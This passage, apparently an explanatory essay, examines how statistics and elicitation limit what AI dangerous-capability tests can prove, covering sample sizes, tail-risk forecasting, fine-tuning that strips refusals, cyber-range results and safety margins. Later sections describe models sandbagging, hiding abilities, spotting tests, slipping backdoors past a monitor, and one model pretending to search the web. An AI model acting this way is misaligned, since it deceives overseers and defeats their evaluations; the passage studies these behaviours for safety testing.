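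If a model fails all n independent attempts at a task, the 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The exact limit is 9.5% after 30 failures, about 3% after 100, and just below 1% after 299, which is the smallest number that supports "below 1%" at 95% confidence. A model with a success rate of 1% or more would fail all 299 attempts at most 5% of the time. This doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 1%, which would also depend on what was plausible before the test.

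A success rate below 1% may still be dangerous if an attacker can keep trying. With a true rate of 0.1%, 5,000 attempts have a better than 99% chance of producing at least one success. Testers therefore have to set the threshold according to how many attempts an attacker can make. To keep the chance of any success in 5,000 attempts below 5%, the rate has to be under about 1 in 100,000, and testers would need roughly 290,000 clean trials to show that. For the same 5% limit, they need about 58 clean trials for every attempt the attacker can make.

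### Tests that could come out either way

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's test puts the burden of proof on the developer. It assumes that the dangerous ability is present, at a rate of p₀ or more, until the results make that implausible. If the model succeeds k times in n trials, the tester calculates how often a model with a rate of exactly p₀ would succeed k times or fewer, and concludes that the ability is absent only if the answer is 5% or less. For a p₀ of 1%, this conclusion requires at least 299 trials if the model never succeeds, and at least 473 if it succeeds once.

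A test also needs power, which here means the chance of clearing a model that is below the threshold. A model with a true success rate of 0.1% has only a 74% chance of completing 299 trials without a success, so the strict test would fail about one such model in four. The 473-trial version, which allows one success, would clear it 92% of the time. A 50-trial test has no power to support "below 1%", because even with no successes the upper limit is 5.8%.

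Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their method to published evaluations and found that several widely cited negative results were underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. Those tests were too small to rule out the abilities, though this doesn't show that the models had them.

Testers can save effort by checking the results as they arrive. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use the sequential probability ratio test, which keeps a running ratio of how well two success rates, say 0.1% and 1%, explain the results so far. Each failure raises the ratio in favour of the lower rate by about 0.9%, and each success cuts it to a tenth. The test ends when the ratio reaches an upper or lower limit. With the same error rates as the 473-trial test, an unbroken run of failures would clear the model after about 322 trials, and a success along the way would add about 254 more. Bukkapatnam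 and Karuturi put the saving at up to 40% on average when the ability is absent. Testers have to fix the limits in advance, because a team that stops whenever the results look good will clear too many dangerous models.

Developers also test for many abilities at once. If a model has ten dangerous abilities, shows each in 1% of trials, and is tested for each in 299 independent trials, the chance of missing at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% error among the ten tests, so each ability needs about 527 clean trials. (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also derive a less strict correction, due to Simes.) The developer needs a correction if it will rely on each of the ten findings separately. If it will release the model only when all ten tests are clean, 299 trials each are enough, because a model with any of the abilities would pass the test for that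 ability at most 5% of the time.

### How far a clean result should move an opinion

A regulator may want to know how much a clean result should change the odds that a model is dangerous. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, answers this by comparing two hypotheses, an elevated harm rate p and an acceptable rate half as large. After n clean trials, the odds on the elevated rate are multiplied by

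Λ₀ = [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If the elevated rate is 1%, a clean result on all of them gives a ratio of about 0.07, which lowers a 50% chance of the elevated rate to about 7%. If the elevated rate is 0.1%, the ratio is 0.77 and the chance falls only to 44%. A clean result is weaker evidence when the harm is rarer, because even a dangerous model would then probably produce one.

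Kaur calculates how many clean trials a developer needs at each rate:

| What the clean result achieves | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% | p = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the odds of the elevated rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Would happen under 5% of the time at rate p | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Cuts the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The last row suits a regulator who starts from even odds and thinks releasing an unsafe model is a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay. Kaur reviewed eight public test suites, the largest with 2,100 items. Most are big enough to test for harms that occur at a rate of 1%, but all are far too small for harms at 0.01%.

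If 100,000 independent trials is the most anyone can run, a clean result cannot even halve the odds for harm rates below about 1.4 in 100,000 at Kaur's settings. For rarer harms, Kaur thinks the field should look for other kinds of evidence instead of asking for bigger benchmarks. The threshold drops to about 0.7 in 100,000 if the safe alternative is a rate near zero, which is closer to what a negative capability claim asserts. It rises to about 9 in 100,000 if the clean result has to cut the odds a hundredfold. The ceiling of 100,000 trials is also a judgement about how many are practical to run. It is low for short chat replies, which developers can generate by the million, and very high for a simulated network attack that takes hours.

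Kaur also works out when a run with no harmful outputs is stronger evidence than a single observed harm. The comparison is between two models that both sometimes do harm, one at a higher rate than the other. For 520 prompts, the clean run is stronger evidence if the higher rate is above about 0.13%, and the single harm is stronger below that. At 1%, the clean run carries 1.4 times as much evidence as one harm, but both results favour the lower rate, because a model with the higher rate should produce about five harms in 520 prompts. If the claim is instead that a model cannot do something at all, Kaur agrees that one reproduced success settles the question, which no number of failures can do.

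The same formula covers expert attackers as well as fixed lists of prompts. Let q₁ be the chance that a testing method succeeds against a dangerous model, and q₀ the chance that it appears to succeed against an acceptable one. A failed campaign then multiplies the odds of danger by (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀). In Kaur's illustration, one failure of a method with q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1 cuts the odds ninefold. The same reduction would take about 4,400 benchmark prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. If q₀ is 0.85 instead, five failed campaigns together reduce the odds by less than that single failure. The success rate against dangerous models is 90% in both cases, so a high attack success rate is a poor guide to how much a failure proves, which depends on the gap between q₁ and q₀.

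This favours a few skilled, thorough attempts over a huge number of weak ones, but it has two requirements that evaluators seldom meet. First, they need a positive control, a model known to have the ability, on which to measure q₁. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the resulting rate. Second, they need to count trials correctly, so a hundred messages from an expert who adapts each one to the last reply count as one trial.

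### "No significant difference" in studies with people

Some developers test whether a model helps people do something dangerous by comparing people who have the model with people who have only ordinary tools such as a search engine. The difference in success rates is called uplift. Suppose 4 of 20 people succeed without the model and 8 of 20 succeed with it. The difference of 20 percentage points is not statistically significant, because the 95% confidence interval, about −8 to +48 points, includes zero. Developers could truthfully report that the study found no significant difference, even though the results are compatible with a model that more than triples the success rate.

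Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend equivalence testing. Researchers decide before the study how large a difference would matter, and claim safety only if the results rule out a difference that large. The usual procedure, two one-sided tests, checks for both a rise and a fall. With a dangerous skill only a rise is worrying, so a one-sided non-inferiority test is enough. *SafeStart* (2026) gives an example from a different kind of safety study, which tests a way of keeping certain models safe when an operator runs fewer of their component networks to save computing. The method passes only if the upper end of a 90% confidence interval for the change in unsafe responses is below 3 percentage points.

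Such a test needs many more people than most uplift studies recruit. If 20% of people succeed with or without the model, and researchers want to rule out a rise of 10 points with the 95% power that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend, they need about 350 people in each group. Choosing the limit is a policy decision that statistics can't settle. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold increase as an example of an effect worth detecting, but a model that quadrupled people's success could pass a test with that limit.

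They also advise against strict corrections for multiple tests. Their advice differs from Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's because it starts from a different assumption. An ordinary uplift study assumes no effect until the data show one, so a Bonferroni correction makes real dangers easier to miss. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi assume that the ability is present, so the same correction reduces the risk of wrongly concluding that it is absent.

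### What engineers found about ultra-high reliability

Software engineers faced the same problem in the early 1990s. Littlewood and Strigini began studying it because some safety-critical systems had to have a failure probability below 10⁻⁹ per hour, as they recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), they concluded that such requirements often lie near or beyond the limit of what anyone can demonstrate. Black-box testing takes far too long, and mathematical models of the software's internal structure don't remove the problem, because confirming their assumptions would also take too much testing. The industrial standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, but as *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out, it also recognises how hard it is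 to demonstrate ultra-high reliability this way.

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains where the 10⁻⁹ comes from and what testing for it would involve. Regulators want a catastrophic failure to be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the working life of an aircraft type, which can be up to a billion flights. A system that has run for n hours without failing, with nothing else known about it, has roughly an even chance of running for another n. (If every failure rate is equally plausible at first, the chance of m more hours without failure is n/(n + m).) To get even those odds for a billion hours, testers would first need about a billion hours without failure, or 115,000 years. Running a thousand copies at once would still take over a century, and the rule of three would triple these figures for 95% confidence.

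Aircraft software does get approved, because engineers can also examine its design and become confident that it contains no serious faults. Bloomfield and Rushby say that someone who is 95% confident of this can, after n hours without a failure, expect about 10n more, so much less testing is needed. They consider reaching such confidence infeasible for machine learning at present, which leaves AI testers with the unfavourable even-chance rule, except in cases like GPT-2 and audio.

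Not every AI claim needs a figure like 10⁻⁹, since many harms are less serious than a plane crash. But some harms may be worse. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that existential risks might require 10⁻¹², though they describe their figures as speculative.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

A single try will usually fail both on a prompt with a 5% chance of drawing out a harmful answer and on one with a one-in-a-billion chance, so a count of successes often can't distinguish them. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates this chance for each prompt and studies how the largest value grows as the number of prompts increases. It converts each probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p). For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score, plotted against that score, is nearly a straight line at the high end.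 The paper fits a line to the ten highest scores and extends it to predict the worst prompt's probability in a much larger set.

They tried this on several Claude models with requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to predict the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their tests of this kind, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but counting zero harmful responses would have given only an upper limit on the risk. The largest deployments they simulated were a thousand times the size of the test set, still far short of the billions of requests that popular models receive. They also drew test and deployment prompts from the same source, so the results don't show how accurate the forecasts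 would be if attackers changed their approach.

To limit computation, Jones and colleagues mostly measured the chance of one particular harmful sentence, although a model can give the same information in many ways. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use importance sampling to estimate the chance of any harmful answer. They alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more readily, collect answers from this altered version, and weight each one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. An answer that is a thousand times more likely from the altered version therefore counts for a thousandth. This method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than sampling the original model repeatedly, but it requires access to the model's weights. The estimate can also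 be too low if the altered version rarely produces some kind of harmful answer that the original would give.

Their results show that a single try can mislead. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when they took only its most likely reply. When they sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Another model judged the replies, so some of these may be false alarms. A judge that wrongly flagged one reply in 10,000 would flag at least one reply to most requests. The chance of a harmful answer also depends on wording. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the same model's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28% with the most effective of 25 ordinary paraphrases. A limit based on thousands of trials with one wording may therefore be almost useless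 for predicting the risk with another.

Other methods avoid the altered model. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model and focus on partial answers that seem likely to lead to the rare event. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses a network's internal activations. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, need only the model's replies. They break a rare event into stages of increasing severity and multiply the chances of passing from each stage to the next, so three stages with a 10% chance each give a probability of one in a thousand. They used as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long answers. The prompts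 came from an artificial distribution, and Eshra and colleagues warn that the estimates are not forecasts of real use.

These methods are better suited to propensity than to capability, because they mostly estimate how often a model will do something it can already do. To apply the staged method to hacking, testers would need a score for partial progress, and the forecast would fail if the last step required a skill unlike those used in the earlier steps. Some of the new results can refute a "cannot" claim but not establish one. For example, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, compute proven lower bounds on the chance of a harmful answer to a given prompt.

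OpenAI has checked similar forecasts against real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took users' conversations with an earlier model and had the new model write the next reply. Before inspecting the results for GPT-5.4, they predicted that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in 0.003% or more of ChatGPT traffic, and an audit after release found none. Their frequency forecasts for known kinds of misbehaviour were typically off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The largest error was for GPT-5.4 using its browser as a calculator while pretending to search the web, which happened 21 times as often as forecast, probably because the simulation didn't match the real system closely enough. The method can't measure behaviour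 rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, and Williams and colleagues note that a million simulated conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million.

### When the trials are not independent or representative

The bound of 3/n assumes n independent trials. Test writers often produce many prompts from a few templates, and a model that fails on one prompt will probably fail on others from the same template. A standard correction divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each family and ρ is the correlation within families. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of only 0.1, 299 trials carry about as much information as 88, and the upper limit rises from 1% to roughly 3%. Kaur treats this correction as a rough guide and recommends modelling the correlation directly. In the extreme case, where the model either always or never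 solves a given task, 300 attempts spread over ten tasks amount to ten trials, and the limit is 26%.

Published results seldom allow readers to make the correction. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, in which Anthropic reported harmful responses on 4 of 328 prompts after sampling five responses to each. These figures put the rate per prompt between 0.3% and 3.1%, but readers can't tell from them how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, which is closer to what users would experience.

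The tasks also have to resemble what the model will face. A clean result on one set of prompts puts no limit on the harm rate for another set unless the developer can show that the two are related. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries, and found the benchmark prompts about three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. Most users aren't attackers, so the benchmarks may still resemble real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of attacks to compare them with. Even a representative sample gives only an average. Suppose a model can break into 0.5% of networks every time and the rest never. A test on 299 randomly chosen networks would find no break-ins 22% of the time, yet an attacker who can choose the target needs only one network that the model can break into.

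The limit also applies only to the prompts and tools that the testers used, so it may be too low if these didn't draw out the model's full ability. A model may also act differently because it can tell that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues asked copies of GPT-5.2 to sort records of the model's behaviour into tests and real use. The copies labelled at least 98.9% of the records from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. Most of the clues were obvious, such as exam-style questions. Recognising a test makes it possible for a model to change its behaviour, but doesn't prove that it does. Replaying real conversations largely removes the clues, but few ordinary conversations involve attempts at anything dangerous, so replays provide little evidence about dangerous capabilities.

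If a model sandbags, its failures all share one cause, so more trials won't help. Let s be the chance that a model with the dangerous ability would deliberately fail every trial. However long the test, a capable model will fail every trial with probability at least s, so a run of failures can't reduce the odds of danger by more than a factor of 1/s. If s is 10%, a million failed trials can lower a 50% chance of danger to about 9% at best. A few hundred would come close to that if a capable model that was trying would succeed 1% of the time. After that, testers gain more from evidence that the model is trying than from further failures.

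## How close do tests come to the most a model can do?

A test score is only a lower bound on what a model can do, however many trials testers run, because a better method may get a higher score. A developer who wants to use the score as an upper bound also has to claim that no method the testers left untried would beat it.

Call the tested methods M, and let E again be every method available to the people the developer is worried about. If those people could also use the testers' methods, then, apart from sampling error,

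best success rate in M ≤ best success rate in E ≤ best success rate in M + g

The left half is true by definition, because M is part of E. The right half adds the claim that no method in E beats the testers' best one by more than g, which the score itself does not support.

### Can anyone support the extra claim?

Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can't tell how close tests come to the most a model can do, at least while they judge ability from behaviour. They argue that there is no principled way to tell when elicitation has reached its best, and that a model can pick up a skill from material in its prompt (in-context learning). For example, a model that narrowly fails at every component of an attack may look safe, then learn what it was missing from a manual it reads partway through the attack.

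Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* is more hopeful. It defines a capability evaluation as a procedure that yields an upper bound on the harm particular models can do in a particular deployment, and then asks what would have to be true for the bound to hold. One of its examples is a model that writes a company's software and might slip in backdoors, hidden weaknesses that let an attacker in later. The evaluation has four steps:

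1. Specify a risk metric, such as the number of backdoors the model inserts over the whole deployment.
2. Construct a proxy task, here a set of programming problems in which the model tries to insert backdoors while a monitor checks its work.
3. Elicit the ability, by having a red team (people who play the attacker) prompt the model to carry out the most promising attacks.
4. Extrapolate from the proxy task to a cautious estimate for the real deployment.

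In elicitation, testers measure a substitute that should be at least as dangerous as the person or model it replaces. If the concern is human misuse, the red team stands in for an attacker who will prompt, equip or retrain the model. If the concern is the model's own conduct, the testers build a version that behaves at least as badly as the real one might once something in deployment triggers it.

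When the attackers are human, the bound depends on whether the testers have more labour and skill than the attackers. Redwood Research imagines a red team of 100 full-time contractors, which probably outnumbers all the lone terrorists who might use the model and is probably more skilled. Testers only have to elicit more from the model than the attackers will, which largely answers the objection that nobody can recognise optimal elicitation.

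Barnett and Thiergart accept that in principle, but add that a bound on misuse is only as reliable as the developer's security. Testers' advantage often comes from special access, such as a version of the model without safety training or permission to train it further, and a thief who copies the weights gets the same access. Testers are also hard to compare with state attackers, whose abilities are classified.

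When a model acts on its own, testers can train it on the dangerous task and reward good performance. If something was holding the model back, training should remove it, because the model scores better without it. But this requires people who can supply good examples or recognise good work. Redwood Research expects that to fail for models well beyond human skill, and Barnett and Thiergart similarly object that nobody can train a model on kinds of software flaw that nobody has discovered. Deliberate underperformance makes testing harder still, and Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, argues that behavioural tests can't establish the most a model can do without the model's cooperation.

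The two accounts are compatible if the claim is specific enough. Evaluators can sometimes put an upper limit on what certain people will get a model to do over a certain period, but not on what anyone could ever get it to do.

### Fixed deployments and open weights

The red team has to stay ahead of attackers for as long as the claim is meant to hold. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can treat the deployment as a series of short, fixed periods and repeat the tests whenever someone publishes a better way of prompting or training models. The red team can read the same publications as the attackers. If a repeat test no longer supports the claim, the developer can restrict the model or withdraw it.

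None of this works once the weights are public. Anyone can then retrain the model, even years later with methods that don't exist yet. Redwood Research doubts that a developer can build a stand-in for the entire machine learning research community. A worrying test result after release would also come too late, since the developer can't recall the copies. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) therefore recommends that developers do this testing before they release a model they can't control afterward, and publish the scores as lower bounds along with the test conditions. Even thorough testing before release covers only the methods known at the time, so to claim anything about future methods, the developer also needs to forecast how much they will add to the model's capabilities.

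### Why ordinary tests underestimate a model

A model that is not underperforming on purpose can still score well below its real ability, for example because its prompts are weak. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open 2024 model, on 36 capture-the-flag problems from a competition for high school students. When an attempt failed, the model read the record of the failure and revised its instructions for the next attempt. It solved more problems this way than by retrying with the original prompt.

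They also allowed more attempts and more steps per attempt, had the model redesign its own workflow, and trained it on 33 of its own successful solutions, all without help from a stronger model. With eight GPU-hours, costing less than $36, the score rose by more than 40% from a baseline of 58%. Some of that rise comes from the scoring, because the baseline counts single attempts, while the improved figure counts a problem as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. The improved figure is a fair measure for an attacker who is cracking a file on their own computer and can retry freely, but a poor one for an attack on a login page that locks after a few wrong passwords.

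Too few samples can hide a great deal. Wei and colleagues cite earlier work in which the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts roughly follows

share solved ≈ exp(−c · k^(−d))

with c and d positive. Suppose a model solves 1% of the problems with one attempt and d is 0.3. It will solve about 10% with ten attempts, 31% with a hundred and 56% with a thousand. A tester who stops at ten reports less than a fifth of what a patient attacker would get. The formula has no ceiling short of 100%, so if it holds, a score that has nearly stopped rising may only mean that the next gain needs ten times the effort.

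Models also do better with longer attempts. AISI found that success on its narrow cybersecurity tasks rose steadily with the number of tokens allowed. For about 8% of the tasks, models succeeded only when allowed 10 million tokens or more, and some tasks took up to 50 million. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Their performance rose with the logarithm of the computing they used, and AISI saw no plateau.

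AISI and Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, both found that newer models make better use of a large budget than older ones. A budget that was adequate for last year's model may therefore hide more of what this year's model can do. Testers sometimes have a practical reason to keep the limit anyway. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that removing the token limit on one AISI benchmark would push success rates so high that researchers could no longer reliably estimate how long a task the models can manage.

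More computing doesn't help everywhere. The Decoder reports that on HealthBench, a set of medical tasks, every model stopped improving within the standard budget. AISI's explanation is that extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. Hacking is therefore one of the areas where a test with a small budget most understates what a model can do.

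Missing tools are another cause. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, went from 5% to 71% when it got new scaffolding. A model trained to copy human demonstrations may also do worse than one that works in its own way. Redwood Research cites as one reason that AI agents on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems, run the scoring program about eight times as often as human experts do. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever succeeds, so it avoids this problem if the model happens to try the best strategy during training.

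Wei and colleagues advise evaluators to increase the number of attempts and steps until the score stops improving, and to show that it has. This is good advice, and following it takes little compute for small models. But a score that has stopped improving only shows that the testers have reached the limit of one method, and another method might score higher.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a language model with public weights. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to find out how dangerous a skilled attacker could make it. They used what they called malicious fine-tuning, retraining the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and at least a million dollars' worth of computing,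 but who could not build a model of this quality from scratch.

The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general ability. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist questions, including some on laboratory protocols with errors inserted by another model. On a set of questions about the stages of making a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained model beat the expert baseline of about 20%. The retrained model was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in protocols.

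Training the model on 264 capture-the-flag hacking problems raised its score on professional-level problems by less than the margin of error. Training it on a stronger model's solutions, or having it choose the best of several possible next steps, never added more than four percentage points. It would need an estimated 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of the professional set. It failed completely on five simulated networks unless it had hints. Most of the failures came from general weaknesses, such as bad time management and giving up too early on promising approaches.

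To judge how dangerous these scores showed the retrained model to be, they compared it with OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged to be below "High", the capability threshold at which its policy calls for stronger safeguards. In OpenAI's own tests, the retrained model beat o3 on only one measure, by one point. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either field.

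This comes much closer to an upper bound than a test of the released model would. Few attackers could match OpenAI's training methods, and the failure of several different techniques suggests that weak testing alone doesn't explain the poor hacking scores. Wallace and colleagues still list ways they may have fallen short. Their training sets were small and contained no real examples of previously unknown software flaws. They used simple tools, and they didn't try training the model on the biological documents OpenAI had filtered out of its original training data.

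The conclusion also depends on OpenAI having been right about o3. In biology there was little room for error, since the retrained model did about as well as o3 on outside tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and OpenAI was already treating its ChatGPT Agent product as High. In hacking the model was further from the threshold, but the result is more likely to go out of date. If the model failed because it planned poorly and used tools poorly, better general methods for training agents could help it. Developers have worked hard on such methods since 2025, and people can still apply them to the model because its weights are public. The test therefore supports a claim about what a well-funded attacker could do with 2025 methods, not about the worst that could ever come of the release.

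### How quickly negative results expire

Some tests are too easy to give an upper bound on what a model can do. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) tested the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, chosen to get a quick upper bound. The model solved some tasks that every public model METR had previously evaluated had failed. METR reported that it could not establish an upper bound with these tasks and would need to develop more hard ones.

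METR nevertheless judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgement on watching the model work and on its knowledge of earlier models. Mythos 5 sometimes misread subtle instructions, and it chose poor measures of success in an open-ended research task. The model's results also fitted the existing trend, as did a little further evidence from Anthropic. This negative capability claim depends on expert judgement, and METR said that a more confident one would require more time, more tests and more information from the developer.

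A negative result can also become outdated while the product's name stays the same. AISI builds cyber ranges, simulated networks for testing attacks. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. No model had yet completed another range, Cooling Tower. In AISI's later tests, a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

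AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt and the two newer models succeeded in every completed run. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the counts as 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run cost $168. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, said AISI had expected the range to last much longer. Twelve successes in twelve independent attempts support a success rate of at least 78%, at 95% confidence.

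That figure applies to the conditions of the test, several of which made the attack easier. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and that no security team, human or AI, was there to respond to the intrusion. A Windows feature that protects stored passwords was also off, because it worked badly in the simulation. A misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal machines without first breaking into the outer ones. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users.

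The result shows that a "cannot" claim about Zero Energy was true of the best model AISI had tried from OpenAI's previous generation but false of the next generation. Given the easy conditions, it doesn't show that these models can break into a well-defended company. AISI adds that better scaffolding, a bigger budget or human guidance could improve the models' performance. If Sol had the same head start, its failures are more informative, because it failed at something easier than AISI had meant to set.

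Before AISI published its result, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* had found that the model could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets". The two findings don't conflict, because the targets were different. But a reader who took "hardened" to mean the same thing in both would have drawn the wrong conclusion about Zero Energy.

### Setting a safety margin

Because scores understate ability and soon go out of date, a developer needs a safety margin between the measured ability and the level it considers dangerous. The margin is large enough if

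measured ability + test error + elicitation allowance + growth during the period < dangerous level

The elicitation allowance is g in the earlier inequality, whose terms must all be in the same units. One possible unit is the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would take. Suppose danger begins at 40-hour tasks and the tested model manages 5-hour ones. The gap is a factor of eight, or three doublings. If test error could account for half a doubling and better elicitation for a whole one, a margin of one and a half doublings remains. Help Net Security cites a METR estimate that AI's ability in software engineering has doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024. At that rate, the developer's newer models would use up the margin in a little over six months. An unchanged model doesn't follow this trend, but people keep finding better ways to use it,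 so its margin needs a growth term too.

Test error comes from ordinary statistics, but the elicitation allowance is harder to justify. A developer could give a second team a larger budget and see how far it gets beyond the first, or look up how far outsiders got beyond the published scores of earlier models. The gains found so far range from OpenAI's four points or less on hacking to the fourteenfold rise for GPT-4 Turbo, so a figure borrowed from another model or task is of little use. Developers don't always attempt a justification. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores companies' safety policies, gave half marks on this point to a policy that listed elicitation methods but didn't explain why they would match the efforts of real attackers.

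The dangerous level also needs to be justified. David Duvenaud, who worked on tests of sabotage at Anthropic, described one method in a talk, *Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds* (2024). His team measured how often a model succeeded in single interactions, simulated the hundreds of thousands of interactions in a year's deployment, and worked backwards to an acceptable success rate for each one. He also warned against tests that are too hard. The ability to guess a person's password by looking at them would be frightening, but a model without it may still be dangerous.

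Barnett and Thiergart object to margins meant to cover future models. Developers expect warning signs, such as success at easier versions of a dangerous task, to appear some time before the dangerous ability does. Nobody has shown that abilities have to appear in that order or with a useful gap between them, and a single improvement in elicitation could bring out the easy and the hard ability together. The objection is weaker against a claim about one existing model over a few months, because the developer can measure both abilities.

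GPT-5.6 Sol shows that a success rate of zero can hide a thin margin. It never completed Zero Energy, but on Irregular's tests of individual skills it had already scored 94% in simulated network attacks and 85% in finding and exploiting software flaws. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% in both. Clymer and colleagues would want to see a model fail easier versions of the task before relying on a margin, and Sol was not failing them. A pass-or-fail result on a whole network can't show whether a model that failed came close. For The Last Ones, AISI also reports the average number of steps each model completes at a given budget, which is more useful for setting a margin because it shows how far a failing model got.

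## Could a model hide an ability from its testers?

Sandbagging, or failing a test on purpose, is the hardest defeater to rule out for a negative capability claim, because the evidence for the claim is that the model failed. Testers can replace weak prompts with better ones, but a sandbagging model can fail those too.

Sandbagging is also hard to measure because the model's real ability may be unknown, as *Propensities Please* (2026) points out. The paper therefore compares the model's score on some questions with its score on others that follow a note. The note says that the questions belong to a dangerous-capability test and that models with high scores will have the ability removed. A lower score after the note is evidence of sandbagging, but a model that underperformed in both conditions would show no drop.

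### Password-locked models

Van der Weij and colleagues formalised the problem for AI testing in 2024. According to *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), they found that frontier models could, when instructed to, underperform on tests of dangerous abilities while keeping their general performance. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises a later experiment in which researchers gave models a target score on a general knowledge test. Models that were better at reasoning and following instructions were more susceptible to these prompts, so work that makes a model more useful may also make it better at deliberately underperforming.

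To find out whether testers can recover a hidden ability, researchers need a model whose hidden ability they can measure. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built such models by training strong models to answer well when the prompt contains a password and to imitate much weaker models otherwise. Testers without the password see only the weak performance. The researchers can use the password to check how much ability a model still has.

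On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, further training on a single correct demonstration often recovered most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples. Training on one kind of problem also unlocked abilities on others, including those behind a different password. But when the demonstrations were often wrong, training on them recovered only part of the ability, however many were used. Reinforcement learning still recovered most of it if testers could recognise good answers and the demonstrations were not too poor. The method is therefore least reliable when a model's hidden ability exceeds the testers' own.

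In 2025, Hofstätter and colleagues compared several methods for recovering abilities from locked models. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) reports that in that comparison, prompting and further training could both work, but only training worked on code. Steering, which adds a fixed push to the model's internal activity, failed. Hofstätter and colleagues recommended training.

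### Can testers recognise deliberate failure?

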